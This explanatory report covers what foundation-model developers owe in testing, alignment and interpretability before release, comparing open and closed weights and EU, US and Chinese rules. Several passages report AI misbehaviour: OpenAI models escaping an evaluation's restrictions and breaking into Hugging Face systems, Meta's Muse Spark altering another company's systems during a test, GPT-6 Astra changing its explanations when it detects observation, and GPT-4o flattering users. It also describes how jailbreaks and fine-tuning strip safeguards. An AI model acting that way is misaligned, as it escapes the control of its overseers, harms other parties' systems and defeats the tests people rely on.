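# What foundation-model developers owe in alignment and interpretability work before releasing a model

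## Weights, release and what developers are asked to do first

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other people adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude, coding assistants and tools that draft medical notes all run on foundation models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, write that these models take a lot of data and computing power to produce and can then support a wide variety of applications. Few companies can afford to build one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Many people build on the finished model, most of whom the developer has never met.

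Developers, governments and researchers disagree about what a developer must do before releasing a model. Some hold that the developer must examine and correct the model before outsiders can use it, and do so more thoroughly when its likely uses are more sensitive. Others reply that this duty would fall on the wrong party, or that nobody yet knows how to fulfill it. Much of the dispute depends on what exactly a company hands over when it releases a model.

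### What each form of release hands over

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large model. The model combines a user's request with these weights to produce an answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples to bring the answers closer to what the developer wants. The finished weights therefore contain most of what the developer paid for in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer.

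People who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to add or remove behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in their style. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, fine-tuning a model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and the gap will probably widen.

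Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send requests through a website, an app or an API (a channel for requests from other software) and receive only the answers. A model offered only this way is called a closed model.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers customise a model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a customised version on its own servers, and the customer uses that version through the same channel as before. OpenAI is now winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had not used the service before, it tightened the rule again in July, and a further step is due in January 2027. Versions that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

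An open-weight model is one whose weights users can download and keep. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper: some companies control all your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the training code. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable current examples, all of them Chinese. He also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber abilities.

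Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access to models published with their data and code and no restrictions on use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the most important boundary for a developer's control at the point where the public can download the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the powers a developer loses by crossing that boundary, four of which stand out.

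| Power of the developer | Hosted access | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring how people use the model | Yes | Yes, including the data that customers train on | No, apart from indirect signs such as altered copies posted in public |
| Refusing a request or a user | Yes | Yes, though a customer's training can weaken the model's own refusals | Only through refusals trained into the weights, which users can remove |
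| Patching a fault for everyone | Yes | Yes for filters around the model; a customised version may need training again | No; the developer can publish a new version and users can ignore it |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes | Yes | No; a website can delete its copy but not anyone else's |

A "yes" in the table means only that the developer has the power, which it may not use well. Users of closed models regularly find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning through an API can also override a hosted model's guardrails, and that hosts still see little of what customers do with the answers. But a host can act on what it does see. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that people had used the model in ways that could support biological weapons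 development. CBS News reports that the company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model would probably not have known about such use.

### Why publication cannot be undone

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, sites where developers share software and models. Nothing in the episode suggests that WizardLM 2 was dangerous, but within hours Microsoft could no longer undo the release.

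Model weights can be copied like any other file. Every copy works as well as the original and can run without contacting the developer. Some developers have chosen release channels that nobody can close. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to switch off.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked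 people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

Although releasing a model's weights is irreversible, some measures can still help afterwards. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the main hosting sites significantly hinders casual malicious users, though not determined ones. The largest open-weight models also need data-centre hardware, and NTIA observes that legal instruments such as takedown requests can be directed at commercial data centres. However, Tse and colleagues note that a well-equipped team can strip a model's safeguards once and post the result for people who could never have done it themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks spread across countries as soon as the weights are released.

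Developers who publish weights accept that release is irreversible. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released two open-weight models, grants this and argues for choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. Because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public, it has to learn anything that should affect the decision before publication.

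### Testing, alignment work and interpretability

"Safety work" before release covers at least three activities, so a company that has done only one can truthfully say it has done safety work.

Testing for dangerous abilities measures what a model can do when someone uses it to cause harm. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into computer systems. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered gpt-oss still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level for biology.

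A test of this kind shows what one team managed to get out of the model with its budget and methods, and another team may get more. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety.

Alignment work is training and testing meant to make a model act as intended and refrain from harm, including when no one is watching. It concerns how the model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. In an internal OpenAI test of how safely models operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time and its successor GPT-6 Astra 3.4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A developer learns from such a figure how often the model departs from what people asked of it in situations like those tested,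 but much less about other situations. OpenAI also found that Astra could recognise when it was being observed and that its written explanations changed accordingly, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. The 3.4% also describes the model as OpenAI trained it, before anyone else has fine-tuned it.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. It can show a developer whether an ability is gone or only hidden, which the model's answers alone may not reveal. For example, a model trained to "unlearn" a hazardous subject may give useless answers about it and so pass a test of its answers. Tse and colleagues report that such training has turned out to obscure the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have defeated leading methods by editing particular directions in the model's activations, the signals that pass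 between its layers. Bengio and colleagues find that interpretability techniques have seen little use in production systems.

Good results in one of these activities do not carry over to the others. A model that knows a great deal of virology but refuses every dangerous question about it is both capable and well aligned. A weak model may routinely ignore its instructions without hurting anyone. A developer can also have excellent scores for capability and alignment without knowing the reasons for them. Which results matter depends on the form of release. Tse and colleagues would have the developer of a hosted model assess the system as it will run, with its filters and refusals in place. For open weights, they would have the developer assess whatever a well-resourced outsider could elicit from the model.

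### Uses the developer does not control

People often mean different things when they worry about uncontrolled use. The most familiar worry is deliberate misuse. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This harm is already happening, and it is intentional. Tests for dangerous abilities are most directly relevant to this kind of use, and refusals help as long as they stay in place.

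Honest use in settings the developer never tested is probably far more common than deliberate misuse. A clinic fine-tunes a model for note-taking, a law firm adapts one for drafting, or a bank puts one in front of its customers. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, so the clinic may end up with a model less safe than the one it downloaded and have no reason to suspect it. A flaw in a popular model also passes into every product built on it. Tests for bioweapons knowledge don't help the clinic, which needs to know how the model behaves on clinical notes after its own changes. The developer could not have tested that version because it did not exist at release.

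Harmful action by the model itself is the danger on the list that alignment work addresses most directly. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. The incident began in a closed developer's own testing, before any question of publishing weights arose. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they would add it if the evidence changed. Their current judgement implies that arguments about rogue models apply to open and closed developers alike, unlike arguments about stripped safeguards, which apply mainly to open ones.

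### Duties, laws and promises

A developer's obligation to test a model can be a moral duty, a legal duty or a voluntary commitment. A moral duty is what the developer owes to the people its model may affect, whether or not anyone has written it down. A legal duty comes from a statute or a court and can be enforced. California's SB 53, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage risk. A voluntary commitment is a promise the company has chosen to make. Since the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, many developers have published safety policies that promise stated safeguards if a model's abilities pass a stated threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Zhang cites one apparent case of a company acting on its promise, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public over cyber risks, and adds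 that nobody knows whether companies would follow these policies under pressure.

WizardLM 2 shows why a developer's promises, legal duties and moral obligations need to be judged separately. The model's makers skipped a test that was a condition of release. Whether they also broke a law depends on where they were and what the law there required. Whether they wronged anyone depends on what the model could do and to whom, which the test might have partly shown. A company that promised little can keep every promise and still owe more, and breaking a promise about a trivial model may not be a serious wrong.

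Part of the question of what a developer owes before release is who else owes something. An adapter may modify the model before it reaches the public, and a deployer may put it to use in a product or an organisation. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, says the business that deploys a system is responsible for its security, whichever kind of model it chose. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues instead divide responsibility among developers, hosting sites and users, and they include the developer's decisions before training. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Colorado's legislature enacted a duty of care for both developers and deployers.

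The other part is how much work is enough for which uses. This is hard to settle because developers don't know the uses. A hospital or a bank has good reason to prefer a model it can run on its own machines, because patients' records and customers' accounts then stay on site. NTIA names health care and finance as the industries where this matters, and notes that local use limits anyone's ability to monitor the model. So some of the most sensitive work may well go to open-weight models, where the developer sees the least of it and can do nothing about it afterwards.

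## What the law requires before a model is released

Among the European Union, the United States and China, the EU requires the most of developers before release. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them for severe risks and reduce any they find, whether or not they publish the weights. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. The US federal government invites developers of leading closed models, but not open-weight ones, to a voluntary review. China regulates online services closely but has so far let its companies publish weights. None of these governments requires interpretability work before release.

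These laws differ in whether they require companies to publish a safety plan or to meet a safety standard. A company under a publication duty complies even if the plan it publishes and follows is weak. Outsiders can criticise the plan, but no regulator can reject the model. Under a safety standard, releasing a model that is too dangerous can break the law even if the company disclosed the danger. So far, American states have mostly required publication, while the EU has gone some way towards a safety standard.

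### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the information for other companies should help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. These duties don't require the model to behave well, so a company could accurately document that its model gives poor medical advice and still meet them.

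The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take just under four months to do that many. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify a model that used less computing power this way.

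Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. A chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), lists the other duties: assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The duty to mitigate means that the Act requires more than publication, because a developer that finds a serious risk has to reduce it.

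A compute threshold is useful because developers can tell before release whether a model will exceed it, but it is a poor guide to how sensitive the model's uses will be. A modest model that many clinics use for patient notes may fall below 10^25 floating-point operations and need no safety testing under these articles, although other parts of the Act deal with high-risk uses. A huge model used mainly for marketing copy still needs the full set of evaluations.

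Open-source developers get a limited exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and they must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A company that publishes weights but forbids certain uses would therefore probably not qualify. Developers that qualify still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

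The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet all their obligations, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. Someone who publishes the weights of a very large model therefore owes the same evaluation and mitigation as a company that keeps its weights private. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, anyone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties, normally by using more than a third of the computing power that was used to train the original.

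Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation for a systemic-risk model to describe any adversarial testing and any adaptations to the model, and gives alignment as an example of an adaptation. One of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles also lists problems of control related to alignment with human intent among the possible systemic risks. A developer therefore has to describe its alignment work, but the Act sets no minimum amount. Articles 51 to 55 do not mention interpretability.

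### The EU's code of practice and its new powers

The Act does not specify how much evaluation or mitigation is enough. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Article 53, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets developers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard, and Article 55 does the same for the obligations on models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so it had to show compliance another way.

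The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a signatory examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The signatory evaluates the model, compares the results with limits it set beforehand, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, it must also complete a report explaining that judgement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

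This procedure comes closer to a safety standard than anything in the American state laws. Its main weakness is that each developer defines its own limits. The AI Office can challenge a limit that looks too generous, but the Code sets no number that every model must meet.

The Code gives more weight to alignment than the Act does. Under an appendix to the Code, signatories are to consider a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) as well as its capabilities. These propensities include misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. A developer therefore cannot base its whole case on what the model is unable to do.

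The Code also calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. The developer must consider its release strategy when choosing these safeguards. For a downloadable model, it would need safeguards that still work after a stranger retrains the model, or good evidence that the model is not dangerous without them. A developer may use interpretability to support its case, but the Code does not require it for release.

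The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A withdrawal order would work well against a hosted service, but if the weights had already been published, it could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

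### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires the most of those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what they will do about them and how they use outside evaluators. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks.

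Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That makes the law stronger than a voluntary safety policy, which a company can abandon without penalty. But the developer still chooses the tests and the thresholds. The attorney general can also act against false statements about risk, but SB 53 gives no one the power to stop a release simply because the model is dangerous.

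SB 53 does not require alignment work as such, but it addresses some of the dangers that alignment work is meant to prevent. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report an incident in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law does not exempt open weights, but its revenue test may have a similar effect. A company that gives its weights away and earns little from them has lighter duties than one that sells access, however many people download the model.

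New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have set a safety standard by barring large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law closer to California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it ran the tests its report describes, which readers of the report can't easily do. In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. The bill proposed that state-approved private bodies certify models and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits.

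### The federal review and its exemption for open weights

No federal statute requires developers to test foundation models before release. In June 2026, President Trump instead ordered a voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

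The order does not require a developer to fix anything the government finds. By its terms, it also cannot be used to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Its benchmark concerns cyber abilities, and the text does not mention alignment, interpretability or open weights.

Officials worked out the details over the summer and presented them to companies at the White House on August 4. They did not publish the framework, and it was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so public knowledge of it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition (*Scoop*, 2026). During the review, a model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs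 of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version, which should make the results more informative because later training can change what a model does.

The framework excludes open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke independently to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The framework also includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities advance sharply. Chinese developers were unlikely to take part in any case. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions says the framework depends on companies that want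 the US government's good opinion, which China does not care about.

Closed developers may not feel free to refuse the review. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that it is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broader launch. The think tank is critical of the administration, but OpenAI confirmed the request.

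These events show that the government can delay a release when it wants to, but the next developer cannot learn from them what a model must do to pass. In a post quoted by The Standard, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that the United States has no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models. He added that a voluntary framework for closed models alone puts the uncertainty on a handful of companies.

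The administration has economic reasons for the exemption. It supports open-weight models because they give startups dependable, cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Competition with China is another likely motive. Nvidia, whose chips run many of these models, also lobbied for them. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a startup group, the Little Tech Association, against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models.

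MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks they should face the same review as closed ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. The same fault would be no less serious in a model people could download, but publishing the weights would exempt version 1.2 from the review.

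This review is mainly about how much a model can do in a cyberattack, and officials would want to know about a dangerous ability whether or not the refusals around it are easy to remove. The common objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards therefore has little force here.

A better defence of the exemption is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber abilities, so officials may learn little new from examining them. But some months later an open model reaches the level at which officials wanted to examine its closed rivals, and anyone can then download it. If the bar for "state-of-the-art" rises with the best closed models, an open model could pass that earlier level without ever counting as state of the art.

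### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a general duty to test models before release. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they will probably have difficulty regulating AI, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

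The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's development, but only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

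As introduced, the bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking it to displace only weaker state laws and to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan's version would still let states require more testing than federal law does, whereas the original might have reduced developers' obligations in some states.

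Several senators want mandatory testing. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary federal review with a compulsory NSA review, with penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her framework would also require developers to report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

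In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Such a duty could require alignment work without naming it, if a careful developer would be expected to do that work. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", which would largely determine how much developers had to do.

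The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to apply to open-weight models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. No developer can do that for copies on other people's machines. But the bill covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and a company that gives its model away may never earn that much. Warner's proposal is better suited to downloaded models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes his plan to prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, which could apply to people who remove a model's safeguards after its release.

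Until Congress acts, the main federal commitments remain voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

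The administration is also considering whether to make American companies state publicly that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. That duty would fall on deployers and would not require anyone to test the models.

### China

China's binding rules apply mainly to services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China.

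Publishing weights for download therefore does not clearly trigger these rules. But many Chinese developers also run a public chatbot on the same model, and the rules do apply to that service. They also apply to anyone who downloads the weights and opens a public service in China, but not to users in other countries.

Work done for the domestic service may still affect the downloaded model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built into their weights. This is alignment work in a narrow sense, since the developer trains the model to behave as the authorities require, but it offers little protection against other dangers. Webster cites a US–UK government analysis which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from trying to develop cyber exploits.

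China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. It is guidance rather than law, so departing from it is not in itself an offence. Regulators and standards bodies can still use such guidance when they write binding rules.

The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He expects them to intervene only when security risks that nobody can mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of open release. Because Chinese models trail the leading American ones, officials may also believe they will see new dangers in American models first and have time to react. Webster bases his view on conversations with Chinese and international experts, since Beijing has not published a threshold. Like an American developer planning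 a closed release, a Chinese developer planning an open one therefore has no public rule for judging when the government may object.

The table compares the duties that apply before or at release as of early December 2026.

| Regime | Who is covered | Duty before or at release | Open weights | Alignment and interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, training-data summary | Exempt from the first two duties if the licence is free and open-source | No required amount of either |
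| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, keep the model secure | No exemption | Developers must describe any alignment work; interpretability not named |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Judge the remaining risk acceptable and report to the AI Office | Safeguards must suit the release strategy and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning | Covers misalignment and loss of control; interpretability optional |
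| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new model | No exemption | Neither required; evading human control counts as a catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Mainly published safety plans | No general exemption | No specific duty to do either |
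| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Audits from 2028 | No general exemption | No specific duty to do either |
| US federal review (voluntary) | Developers of leading closed models that pose national security risks | Offer the government access for up to 30 days | Excluded | Neither named in the executive order |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services in mainland China | Security assessment and algorithm registration for services that could influence opinion | Publication alone not clearly covered | Political content control; no interpretability condition |

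## The case for testing and aligning every capable model before release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. He said this on 27 July 2026, during an argument in Washington over how to respond to Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that dozens of technology companies, but not Anthropic, had just signed a letter against curbs on open models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic was lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors that threatened its business.

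Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, because developers have so little control over them after release.

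His remedy is mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from startups and universities. He would wait for the test results before judging whether an open model is too dangerous and whether anything can make it safer.

### The argument, premise by premise

Amodei and others who favour a duty before release rarely lay out their reasoning as a formal argument. It goes roughly like this:

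1. Some models can foreseeably help people cause grave harm, or cause it themselves.
2. Before release, the developer is better placed than anyone else to find the danger and reduce it.
3. The developer cannot fully undo a release.
4. Anyone who can foresee that their own act may gravely harm others, and can reduce the danger at reasonable cost, must do so before acting.
5. The cost of testing and correcting a capable model is reasonable, given the harm this could prevent.
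6. Therefore the developer must test the model, and correct it where necessary, before releasing it.

The claims about foreseeable harm, the developer's position and irreversible release are factual, and evidence could overturn any of them. Premise 4 is moral, and premise 5 is partly factual and partly moral. A company can calculate what a month of testing costs, but deciding how long users should wait for a useful model to avoid a small chance of disaster is a moral judgement.

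The strongest evidence of foreseeable harm is in cybersecurity. In 2023 and 2024 Amodei thought the risks were too unclear for binding rules, and in 2025 Anthropic supported laws such as California's SB 53 that mainly require developers to publish information. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that such laws are no longer enough. His main example is Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's summary of its policy proposals, which has the same title as the essay.

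He wrote in June that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks, and that serious risks from models acting on their own may come shortly after. In July he explained that biology worries him so much because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts the security argument in principle but finds the public evidence incomplete on whether current models are that dangerous. The firm thinks the argument becomes much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at offensive security. This uncertainty matters less for testing than for withholding, because a reasonable suspicion of danger is enough to justify a test, while keeping a useful model from everyone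 requires better evidence.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the duty should fall on developers because their choices largely determine the risk. In his account, whether someone can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how the developer tested them, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it and how well the developer can look inside it. A hospital that downloads a finished model has neither the training records nor the staff to repeat this work. The argument is more convincing for dangers already in the model, such as knowledge of pathogens, than for a fault that appears only when a particular hospital uses the model on its own notes.

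The premise that release is irreversible applies most strongly to published weights, so the argument supports a stricter duty for open models than for closed ones, even though Amodei asks for the same tests on both.

Waiting until release to start testing for loss of control may also be too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, and a test scheduled just before release would not have prevented that. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would cover such cases. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), they would require developers to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.

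In other fields, most people already accept that makers should test potentially dangerous products before releasing them. Amodei compares AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if their makers design them badly. We don't let an aircraft maker test an unproven wing on paying passengers. A crash could also kill people on the ground, who never agreed to the risk. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar point about consent when they warn that, without substantial progress on safeguards and standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

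### Testing, disclosing, aligning and withholding

People who accept this argument can still disagree about what the developer owes. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives a beginner useful help with a dangerous pathogen. If the company has only a duty to test, it has already met that duty. If it also has a duty to disclose, it must publish the result. A duty to align would require the company to train the model further until the model stops giving such help, and a duty to withhold would prohibit release if that training fails.

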